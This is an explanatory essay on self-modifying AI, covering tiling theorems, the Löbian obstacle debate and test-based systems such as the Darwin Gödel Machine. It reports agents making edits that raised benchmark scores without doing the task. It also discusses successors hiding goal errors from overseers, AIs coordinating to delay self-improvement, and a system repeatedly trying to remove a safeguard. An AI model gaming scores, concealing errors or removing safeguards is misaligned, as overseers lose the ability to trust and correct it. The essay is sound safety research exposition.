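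The agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes, so its estimates for them can become nonsense. The usual remedy is to make it try such actions now and then, but Diffractor's argument breaks down for agents that do this. Diffractor presented the proof as preliminary, and in the discussion below it he also became less confident of another assumption, about how far an agent can trust its future estimates when it reasons from a supposition.

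### Modifications that the theorem leaves out

Limited Self-Modification is the assumption that most obviously restricts the 2025 theorem. The theorem covers an agent that considers changing its response to one observation, but not one that considers changing its decision rule, such as from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1, because a new rule would usually change the responses to many observations at once.

Other changes fall outside the formalism. A steadier grip, for example, would change how well the road-builder's action works, but not which action it chooses. The formalism also assumes that every self-modification succeeds, and it cannot represent a change that depends on the agent's current policy. So an agent could satisfy all five assumptions and still want to rewrite itself as something faster, with a different way of thinking. Most of the concern about self-modifying AI is about such rewrites.

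Demski and colleagues call the restrictions severe and believe that later work can relax Limited Self-Modification considerably. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience, because such an agent can never observe all the effects of a change that alters infinitely many responses.

Fairness can also fail, in a way that matters particularly for UDT. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an agent following evidential decision theory would turn itself into one that tries to benefit agents whose choices were correlated with the original agent's when it made the change. The new agent would not cooperate in the same way with agents whose choices were correlated only with its own later choices. A commenter on the forum post *in defense of open minded udt* thinks that this argument extends to updateless agents, and that UDT is therefore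 probably not stable under its own judgement.

Suppose the road-builder believes that a distant builder of the same design will make the same decision as he does on Monday about rewiring himself, but that their decisions on Tuesday are unrelated. If he rewires himself on Monday to help the other builder on Tuesday, he can expect the other to do the same for him, but if he waits until Tuesday to decide to help, he can expect nothing in return. He helps on Tuesday in both cases, but rewiring himself is worth more.

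This violates Fine-Grained Fairness, so the theorem does not apply. How serious the objection is depends on how often one agent's decision to modify itself is evidence about what other agents will do. That might be common if many copies of the same AI system were running at once.

### Being updateless while still thinking

An agent that cannot compute everything at once also needs a different prior. UDT judges actions by the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. An agent that directly combined UDT with a logical inductor would base its decisions on the beliefs it had before doing any thinking.

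Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it has since worked out, unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of the game in which the player pays 10 dollars after heads. The coin is now biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the player watches some practice tosses first.

In version A, the predictor considers only what the player would do after the practice tosses that actually took place. If h is the player's estimate of the chance of heads, paying has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After 20 heads in a row the estimate is 21/22, so a UDT 1.1 agent does not pay.

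In version B, the predictor pays out with a probability equal to the chance that the player would have paid, averaged over all possible practice tosses. Deciding to pay after 20 heads now also raises the chance of a payout when the practice tosses went differently. Deciding to pay after any given set of practice tosses brings in 100 × 0.5 = 50 dollars and costs at most 10, with both amounts multiplied by the probability of that set. The agent therefore pays whatever tosses it has seen.

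The same rule, UDT 1.1, produces both results. The agent acts on the new evidence in version A because its choice there does not affect what happens in the other cases. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, so that a poor starting point does little harm once the agent has thought for longer. They do not yet know how to guarantee this.

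One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. One proposal is to treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. But a logical inductor sets prices for only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. The inductor would therefore have no prices for the observations that UDT requires it to consider.

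In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat filled this gap with extra rules for long sentences. Under these rules, each day's change in prices amounts to learning one fact, the new price list. The rules still permit silly beliefs. For example, an inductor could be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which gives any change probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this sort would allow a tiling theorem for a version of UDT 1.0 with limited computing power. Demski's earlier work with Martín Soto had produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not a good one and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

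### An error that shrinks with experience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript online by June 2026, tries to prove such a theorem. It lists no author, journal or conference, and nobody appears to have reviewed it, so its proofs deserve more caution than those of the 2025 paper.

Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax fails by some amount ε, as it did by 0.4 metres when the builder expected 11.6 instead of 12. The other steps in the chain leave this error unchanged, so the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most ε. Small errors in Action Coordination and in Knowledge of Decision Procedure likewise add to the total error without multiplying it.

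The manuscript then tries to show that these errors fade as the agent learns, using a model of a learning agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023. The agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. Each hypothesis recommends a combination of actions and promises a reward, and the agent tests the hypotheses and records whether it received the promised rewards. If a hypothesis recommends the best combination and promises slightly less than that combination is worth, it will keep passing these tests. The agent's own estimates cannot stay below that promise forever, and on average they cannot exceed the reward the agent receives. Its average reward per round therefore approaches the best available.

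The average shortfall therefore tends to zero. If the best combination gives 12 metres and the next best gives 11, each bad choice loses at least 1 metre. An average shortfall of 0.02 metres so far then means the agent has chosen badly in at most 2% of rounds.

This theorem replaces exact knowledge with a track record, but it needs other assumptions. One version assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in another. Suppose that option A pays 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and option B pays 0.8 or 0.1, respectively. A pays more in either case. But B has the higher expected value if agents that choose A tend to make the choice elsewhere that leads to 0.2, and agents that choose B tend to make the one that leads to 0.8. Excluding such cases also excludes some of the help that UDT 1.0 can get in the button game, where an agent that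 reasons the same way on both tries could treat its own green press as evidence that the other will be green.

A second version drops this independence condition and requires the agent to explore. The agent must try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but the share of rounds it spends exploring must shrink towards zero. Each combination must also keep the same average reward over time. The agent never has to try a self-modification. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the builder can learn the value of rewiring himself to take route 5 by laying gravel and then taking route 5 without rewiring.

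These conditions are reasonable for a program that places thousands of similar advertisements. They are much less reasonable for an agent whose options include collapsing a bridge, because it would have to try that option repeatedly. An agent that decides only once cannot use this version, as the manuscript acknowledges.

An average that tends to zero also permits occasional large errors. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and in no others. This happens 7 times in the first million rounds, so the average is close to zero, as the theorem requires. But if the modification is permanent, acting on that preference once changes the agent for all later rounds.

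## The argument that self-modification is unsafe without a theory of trust

One permanent change can alter an agent for the rest of its existence, and no theorem yet rules out harmful changes for a realistic agent. MIRI researchers have argued that people should therefore understand reflective trust before they build powerful self-modifying systems. The argument runs through papers, interviews and forum discussions, mostly from 2013 to 2016. Put together, it has five premises:

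1. Capable agents have reason to modify themselves or build successors.
2. To do this well, they must judge successors whose actions they cannot predict.
3. The known ways of judging successors fail in opposite directions. Some agents trust too little and weaken themselves or shut down, while others trust too much and postpone their task forever.
4. Without a theory of trust, designers cannot say how an agent will settle the matter.
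5. Errors accumulate over many changes.

One possible conclusion is that a self-modifying system built without a theory of trust would probably fail. A weaker conclusion is that nobody could show in advance that the system would be safe. The stronger conclusion needs its own support, because a system may be safe even if nobody can show that it is.

### Whether agents would want to change (premise 1)

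In the 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein traces MIRI's research to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. A more capable agent would achieve almost any goal better, so an agent that could improve itself seems to have a reason to do so.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, objects that an AI would fear a more capable successor for the same reasons that people fear a more capable AI. He uses "fear" to mean only that the AI would act to avoid the danger. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI and gives it a copy of its own objective. If that objective counts only the clips an AI makes itself, the new AI will compete with the old one for metal.

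The first AI could instead have the new one trained on a single objective that the two share. The new AI might still learn to want something else, because training often instils a goal that was only correlated with reward. Salib describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key helped the program earn more reward. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the program still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, the first AI might have come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor came to value casting them.

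Salib argues that an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. If it recognises the danger first, it will wait until it has solved alignment. If it solves alignment first, it can improve itself as soon as it gains that ability. Salib expects recognition to come first, because it seems the easiest, and alignment last. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks that AIs could hold one another to this pause, since programs may find it easier than people to cooperate.

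An agent may recognise the danger and go ahead anyway. With the figures given earlier, the road-builder gains by handing over whenever his successor has more than a 25% chance of keeping the goal. If a successor without the goal would also tear up 10 kilometres of existing road, the threshold rises only to 40%. A builder who saw a 55% chance of losing the goal would still hand over, though people who live near the road might want the goal to be much more likely to survive.

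Salib's pause also ends when the AI believes, perhaps wrongly, that it has solved alignment. An AI that overestimated its ability to judge successors would pause too briefly or not at all. His argument gives reason to expect fewer attempts at self-improvement, but it also assumes that a sensible agent would want a solution to the problem of trust before trying to improve itself.

Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student working on machine learning, pointed out in a forum discussion with MIRI researchers that almost any form of learning is self-modification. An agent that refused every change to itself could not learn. Premise 1 therefore seems well supported for small changes but less certain for the creation of radically different successors.

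### Keeping part of the agent fixed (premise 2)

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare a military drone with an artificial general commanding an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general would need far more freedom and would devise unforeseen strategies, so verifying its behaviour would be a different kind of problem. An agent that builds a successor more intelligent than itself is in the same position as engineers who must approve the general.

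Designers might avoid the problem by keeping the top level of the system fixed, so that the learning algorithm stays the same while the system it trains becomes very powerful. In 2024, a commenter suggested to Demski that this could make it easier to argue that an AI will end up with desirable properties. The commenter thought current deep learning clearly belonged to a broad class of systems that do not fully improve themselves.

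A participant in the earlier forum discussions illustrated the idea with a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action that has more than a negligible chance of pressing the button, or whose result it can't predict. The designers then let the robot rewrite its own code, provided that the safety module approves each change. The participant asked whether the module would have to reject even a harmless change, such as a faster sorting routine.

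An engineer can justify replacing one sorting routine with another by proving that the two always give the same output. A new planning program is harder to approve. If a separate module stays in place and checks each action the new planner proposes, nobody has to trust the planner in advance. But the module can approve only actions whose effects it can predict. A planner much cleverer than the module will propose many actions that fail this test, and the module will veto them all. If the designers want those actions, they have to improve the module, and then they need a reason to trust its replacement.

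Demski worried instead about inner agents, meaning parts of a learning system that pursue their own goals and may favour self-improvement. Developers can't rule these out when they don't know what algorithm the system has found. A fixed training procedure would not stop such an agent from designing a successor. The commenter replied that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would have to show that its parts were too limited to do this. Demski doubted that studying where training eventually leads would provide that guarantee, because interesting learning systems take too long to get there.

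*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) discusses a reviewer's proposal that an agent could improve some of its components as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. Soares replies that MIRI tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help, though he gives no details. The same reviewer suggests adding enough soundness axioms for any finite number of successors. Soares accepts that this helps in a sense, but he wants to know why current models of reasoning cannot handle self-reference, which adding axioms would not explain.

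Keeping the top level fixed may also slow a system's improvement. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper that introduced hyperagents, a type of self-improving system, fixed, handcrafted top levels limit how fast existing systems can improve. If that is right, developers who want faster progress will have a reason to let the system change its top level too.

A fixed top level can still work if it can check everything that matters. Premise 2 applies fully only when the agent can replace its checker, or when its successors act in ways the checker cannot check.

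### Machine-learning critics and human self-trust (premise 3)

The failures in premise 3 arise in idealised agents that act on proofs. Steinhardt doubted that a real AI could prove its changes were safe, or that it would need to. He thought MIRI separated self-modification too sharply from other kinds of learning, and that mathematical logic somewhat obscured the issue. He also expected that most of the problems MIRI was studying would have to be solved to build any AI, and that researchers would solve them as a side effect of more fundamental work.

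Yudkowsky answered that proofs were an obvious place to start if an AI had to make a billion successive changes to itself without a significant independent risk at each one. He thought the eventual solution might share some properties with logic even if the AI did not prove theorems about its changes.

Steinhardt returned to the subject under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post by MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser. He made two main points:

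- People seem perfectly able to predict their own future behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs should be different.
- Programmers routinely prove facts about how particular programs behave, even though no procedure can decide such facts for all programs.

Paul Christiano replied that nobody yet understood a formal framework that could capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He argued that if human reasoning has a natural formal description, then people who reason this way show that there is something left to discover. He also considered the comparison with ordinary program analysis a bit unfair. Simple Gödel-style arguments show that certain facts about proof-searching programs are unprovable, and most interesting ways of reasoning are harder to analyse than a simple proof search.

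Steinhardt thought the theorems of Gödel and Löb were a strange place to begin, because human reasoning seems so far from running into them, but he clarified that he did not think human success made the question worthless. He also wanted a concrete example of an AI that would run into the obstacle. The examples he knew from AI and program verification all suggested that an AI would not.

Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a complete computer copy of his own brain that tried to become superintelligent without losing his values. The copy would have to make billions of mostly small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected that if it relied on careful human reasoning, it would end up with very different values or stop working altogether, unless it realised that it could not reach the confidence each change required and left most of the changes unmade.

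This thought experiment weakens the argument from human experience, because nobody has made billions of changes to their own mind. But it relies on Fallenstein's expectation of what the copy would do, and she did not claim to have shown it.

In reply, Steinhardt described how an agent could check a proposed change with ordinary methods. The agent sorts all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. For the pumps in a mine, the groups might be "dry", "wet" and "flooded". If no path of arrows leads from "dry" to "flooded", a mine that starts dry will not flood. The method may reject safe changes, because a path can combine transitions that never happen together, but the agent can choose changes that are easy to check.

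Fallenstein agreed that the general undecidability of programs was not the issue. She objected that checks of this kind follow the successor's behaviour in detail. People who build the first AI in a long series cannot examine the design of the millionth, which will use principles they don't understand. They would have to reason that every AI in the series builds only safe successors because the AI before it did the same. The first AI isn't clever enough to understand the millionth either, so it must reason the same way, and Löb's theorem blocks this reasoning. She conceded that she could not produce the example Steinhardt wanted, since nobody could yet write down any general AI.

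Steinhardt and Fallenstein roughly agreed on where they differed. Steinhardt thought there was likely a form of reasoning that is closer to human thought than to formal logic, is not subject to Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Fallenstein thought this was possible but not very likely. She also wondered how anyone would find it, arguing that ordinary AI research is unlikely to come across it by accident unless almost every kind of reasoning turns out to be easy to make safe.

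Three years later, Soares agreed with critics that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He also agreed with a reviewer that a principled way of reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the difficulties of proof-based agents. But he did not accept that heuristics (rules of thumb) make the problem disappear. He argued that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that could not work even in principle.

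Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published the same year, shows that a reasoner can have a substantial kind of self-trust without violating Löb's theorem. The critics had expected this. But its guarantees hold only in the long run and do not cover a single hand-over to a new kind of successor. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for agents that require proofs. For other agents, the evidence shows a gap in what researchers can guarantee, not that the agents would shut down or procrastinate.

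### Leaving the problem to a capable agent (premise 4)

Christiano agreed with MIRI that researchers lacked a theory of this kind of reasoning, but he doubted that AI safety depended on finding one in advance. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares human values and estimates every quantity at least as well as people do. To decide whether to create a successor, the agent estimates the expected value of a future that contains the successor, as it would any other quantity. If it does not predictably overestimate or underestimate that value, it will give the right weight to the successor's risks and benefits. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that people could also safely leave it to an AI of that level.

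He considers the worry that an agent might need so much confidence before each change that careless competitors would overtake it. He replies that a human-level AI would be as good as people at making systems reliable, so it could do this work when the need arose. People could still save time by doing the work earlier, but he suspects not much.

Another worry is that the first AI might reject some valid form of reasoning and then design every successor to reject it too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt whatever forms of reasoning lead to correct predictions. People learn how far to trust themselves from experience, not from an axiom. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats those of wise colleagues, which can be strong evidence but may be overturned by further facts.

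Soares and Fallenstein chose MIRI's research topics partly by asking which problems people could safely delegate to machines. They would leave computer vision to a capable AI engineer, even one that saw poorly, because better sight would help it with most goals. But they would not leave the design of an AI that accepts correction to an AI that had a reason to deceive its programmers.

They also thought it risky to delegate to an AI a task that people did not yet understand. For example, people who lacked probability theory could only ask an AI for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and they might not notice if the answer was bad. Probability theory would let them ask for a faster approximation to ideal probabilistic reasoning and give them some idea of what counted as success.

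Soares and Fallenstein used chess as a model for what a theory could contribute. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from a position. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can learn from the description what their practical methods are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of sound reasoning about successors.

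In a footnote, they concede Christiano's central point that an agent that reasoned perfectly about facts it had not had time to compute would also reason well about its successors. But they consider it prudent to check its reasoning about successors separately, because human designers make mistakes and much depends on that reasoning.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether designers could build the agent that Christiano assumes. An agent can learn to make good estimates about bridges because it sees which bridges fall down. But it may see how a much more capable successor behaves only after handing over control, too late to correct the decision. Good estimates in other areas would be some evidence, but not proof, that the agent judges successors well. The 2025 tiling theorem has a similar gap, because it assumes that an agent doesn't underestimate choices it has yet to work out.

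Christiano's argument shows that premise 4 is too strong if it means that designers could know what to expect only from a mathematical theory. Over a long series of small, reversible changes, an agent could compare its predictions with the results, and people could watch how it decides. In 2016, Soares guessed that the remaining dispute was mainly about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He thought it would be harder than his critics did, and he was more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first.

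### How errors accumulate (premise 5)

If every change has the same independent probability p of causing a disaster, an agent gets through n changes safely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a million and n at a million, the chance of safety is about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require p to be about one in a hundred million. For the billion changes Yudkowsky mentioned, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

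These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as a few illustrative cases show.

| Assumptions | Chance of no lasting disaster |
|---|---|
| A million changes, each with an independent risk of one in a million | 37% |
| The same, but with a risk of one in a hundred million | 99% |
| A million changes with an average risk of one in a million, all due to a possible flaw in the agent's way of checking changes | 90% |
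| A million changes with an independent risk of one in a million, where overseers reverse 99% of the errors in time | 99% |
| Fifty changes, each with an independent risk of one in a million | 99.995% |

Christiano thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply an AI's efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13. He argues that once AIs do most of the design work, a few dozen such improvements would make them so much better at it that the earlier work would be obsolete. Fifty changes would have a 99% chance of all being safe if each carried a risk of about one in 5,000.

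An agent could collect small changes and install them together whenever they added up to a 30% improvement. At worst, waiting would leave it working at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have reached. A batch may still contain thousands of separate edits, each of which could go wrong. Christiano replies that ordinary software updates also combine many small features, and that failures in related changes tend to occur together.

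In the third row of the table, there is a 10% chance that the agent's method of checking changes has a hidden flaw. Each change has a one in 100,000 risk if the flaw exists and no risk otherwise. The average risk per change is still one in a million, but the agent now has a 90% chance of getting through all million changes. One investigation of the checking method could remove the whole risk, so it is also clearer where people should look.

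However, correlated errors can make oversight worse. Christiano expects that an unforeseen situation would rarely cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once. But if the same flawed designer built all the supervisors, they might all miss the same mistake. His argument is strongest when errors in successive changes are closely related but errors in the supervisors are not.

Repairing errors also lowers the risk. If overseers reverse 99 of every 100 errors before they do lasting harm, a risk of one in a million becomes one in a hundred million. Christiano points out that earlier versions of a system can watch their successors. He considers self-concealing errors the most serious kind, but thinks they are probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Such an error would have to leave the program working almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal.

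Soares and Fallenstein are less confident that people could repair an error in an agent's goals. They argue that an agent has a default incentive to preserve its current preferences, even if these conflict with what its programmers intended. A successor with the wrong goal may therefore have a reason to hide the error, unlike one with a damaged sorting routine. The 99% repair rate in the table might be realistic for most errors but far too high for the few that affect the agent's goals, which matter most.

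Risks might also fall as the agent improves. One participant in the 2013 discussion observed that if the first change had a 1% chance of disaster and each later change were a tenth as risky as the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% no matter how many changes followed. Another asked why the risk should fall so quickly. An agent that becomes better at checking changes may also attempt more ambitious ones, so improvement alone does not guarantee that each change will be safer than the last.

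Steinhardt proposed a more general way to limit the total, based on martingales, a tool from probability theory. Fallenstein worked out how it might apply. Let X be a measure of the agent's condition between 0 and 1, where 0 means an irreversible disaster. Suppose the agent makes a change only if the expected value of X afterwards is at least as high as before:

E(X after the change) ≥ X before the change.

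Since X is never above 1, its expected value can't be higher than the probability that no disaster has happened. So if X starts at 0.9, the agent has at least a 90% chance of never having a disaster, however many changes it makes.

The rule limits the total risk an agent can take. For example, suppose each change carries a 1% chance of reducing X to 0. To satisfy the rule, a successful change must raise X from 0.9 to at least 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909. After ten such changes, X would be at least 0.995. An eleventh would have to raise X above 1, which is impossible, so the agent could take no more risks of that size.

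Fallenstein saw this mostly as a restatement of what people want, since it gives no way to measure X or ensure that X never falls on average. Steinhardt thought the restatement useful because it suggested a possible design, in which an agent accepts a risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. Tests can supply them if future situations resemble the tested ones, but a self-modifying agent keeps moving into new situations.

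### Probable failure and unproven safety

The claim that such a system would probably fail requires the five premises and an estimate of how many risky changes the agent will make, how closely their errors are related, and how often anyone can repair them. The theorems do not provide these numbers, and no one in these exchanges had measured them for an advanced agent. The table shows that plausible assumptions can put the chance of safety anywhere from 37% to almost 100%. "Probably" is therefore a judgement that depends largely on how likely one thinks a capable agent is to have slightly wrong goals and resist correction.

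The claim that nobody could show the system to be safe requires weaker assumptions. Even if the agent would choose good successors, its builders would need reason to believe this. Soares and Fallenstein do not think extensive testing combined with intuition is enough when the stakes are so high. They give the example of a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which Bird and Layzell used to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features the designers thought relevant.

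The strength of the weaker claim depends on what counts as showing that a system is safe. If only a mathematical proof counts, few complex machines would pass, self-modifying or not. If strong empirical evidence also counts, people may be able to show that an agent is safe through small changes that they can observe and reverse. The claim is most convincing for large changes, because the old version's record is then weak evidence about the new one and people may have no chance to correct a mistake.

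Neither claim implies that Löb's theorem will prevent people from building advanced AI, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not believe in 2013 that it would. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone able to build a safe AI would by then no longer have trouble with the Löbian obstacle, and that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on the obstacle would bring people closer to building one. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, in contrast to a system designed with safety in mind from the beginning. On this view, developers may well build a self-improving system without knowing why it would stay safe.

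Even the weaker claim gives designers a reason to want safeguards that an agent would choose to keep, which is what Demski wants. Suppose a system tries to remove a safeguard once a day, and its builders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others. Over a year, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. If the system does not want to remove the safeguard, this particular risk does not accumulate.

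Demski would prove safety properties of the whole system rather than have an AI prove that each of its actions is safe. He would also show that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and examine what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He acknowledges that tiling results are still far from realistic enough to give developers non-obvious advice.

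## Self-modifying systems that rely on tests instead of proofs

In recent years, several groups have built programs that rewrite parts of their own code and keep changes that do well on tests. These programs do not prove that a change is beneficial, and they run without any theory of reflective trust. The best-known earlier design, the Gödel machine, required proofs, and its difficulties explain why the newer programs do not.

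### Why nobody has built a practical Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out exactly what the Gödel machine has to prove before it rewrites itself. A part of its program, the proof searcher, writes candidate replacements for the machine's code and looks for a proof that

u(install the replacement now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching),

where u is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, what the builders know about the environment, and the machine's initial code. The replacement may overwrite the searcher itself.

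The right-hand side of the inequality covers every replacement the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that installing this one now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in this sense. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. A machine with a false axiom about how much a bridge can carry might validly prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

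When asked what would prevent later changes from being destructive, Schmidhuber answered that a Gödel machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful given all the later ones. Fallenstein and Soares expect the machine to be unable to find such a proof.

The search for proofs is also extremely slow. The searcher tries programs that write proofs and gives each one a probability P that falls with its length. In phase i, it runs every program whose P is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. Suppose the programming language has 64 instructions, and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 64⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹²⁰, so it first runs in phase 120. By then the searcher may have run other programs for about 2¹²⁰ steps, which would take more than 40 billion years at a billion billion steps a second.

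The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after proving that the new searcher is better. Schmidhuber ends with the open practical question of which useful theorems the builders should supply as extra axioms so that the machine does not have to start from scratch.

It is unclear what axioms a proof about today's AI systems would use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The effect of even this apparently useful tool depends on the task and on how developers trained the underlying language model. A tool optimised for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice whether such a change is beneficial.

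Schmidhuber had already worked on self-modifying programs that relied on experience. In his success-story algorithm, the program checks from time to time whether each change still in force has led to a higher rate of reward, and undoes the changes that have not. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory because the older method does not necessarily favour changes that are provably the best. The older method also restores only the program's code, so it cannot repair damage that a bad change has already caused, such as a collapsed bridge.

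### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment. It starts from a single coding agent made of a large language model and Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite the Python code, but the language model stays frozen.

Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but it can pick any of them.
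2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its code to produce a child.
3. The child attempts ten coding tasks. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code.
4. If it passes, it attempts more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on the benchmark SWE-bench, which consists of problems in existing software projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on whichever benchmark had not been used to select them.

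| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent selected on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent selected on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

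The gains carried over to other models and tasks, so some of what the agents learned was generally useful. For example, they learned to replace a few lines of a file without rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. But the Polyglot scores also show a danger of relying on tests. The first agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, while the best agent scored 7.3 percentage points lower on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour agents that were lucky or that happen to suit the chosen tasks.

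When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the modified agents had become better at modifying agents. Progress was also worse when the system kept only the latest working version, because a poor change then held back every later version.

The archive lets the system return to any earlier agent, so a poor change wastes little more than a test run. In two rounds of the SWE-bench run, the child scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later included an agent better than all its predecessors. The argument that errors accumulate over many changes is therefore weak here, because people keep every version and can discard the bad ones.

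The agent does not have to trust its own reasoning either. It only proposes changes, like the suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's design, and the system uses tests to decide what happens to them. The agent cannot change how the system selects parents or maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, however, agents made some edits that raised the measured score without doing the task. This happened more often when they could see the scoring code.

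According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley–Gödel Machine selects agents by how productive their whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that other systems, including hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Designers of such systems have to decide what the systems should not be able to edit, and the scoring code is an obvious candidate.

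### A fixed budget for mistaken changes

Benchmark scores vary by chance, so a system that tries enough useless changes will eventually accept one. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing the test, about five in every hundred will pass. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which *SGM* (2025) introduces, sets a limit on the total risk. Let αₖ be the greatest chance that test k accepts a change that brings no improvement. Then

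P(the system ever accepts such a change) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ,

where δ is a budget that the designers fix in advance. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that has happened before it.

Suppose the designers set δ at 5% and plan for 100 tests. If test k gets a share of the budget proportional to 1/k, the first test gets 0.96%, the tenth 0.096% and the hundredth 0.0096%. The risk of a mistaken change stays below 5% over the whole series, instead of growing with each change.

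Later tests need more evidence because each gets a smaller share of the allowed probability of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, certifying an observed average gain of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would take about 930 tasks in the first test and 1,850 in the hundredth. Sharper methods can require fewer tasks.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), by a group at JPMorgan Chase, builds this idea into a larger architecture. The language model is again frozen, but the agent can adjust a small component that chooses among standing instructions, and it can edit the surrounding code. The k-th test's share of the budget shrinks slightly faster than 1/k, so the designers do not have to fix the number of tests in advance.

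To evaluate an edit to the surrounding code, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It then calculates a lower limit for the average gain. An ordinary statistical test assumes a sample size fixed beforehand, so someone who checks after every task and stops when the results look good will accept too many useless changes. The architecture uses a limit that remains valid however often the system checks. It accepts the edit if

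lower limit − ε × W ≥ −tolerance.

Here W measures how far apart the two versions' scores are. The term ε × W allows for situations that the edited agent may bring about but that the system didn't test. If the edit fails the test, the agent keeps its old code. In either case, the system records the decision and how much of the budget it used.

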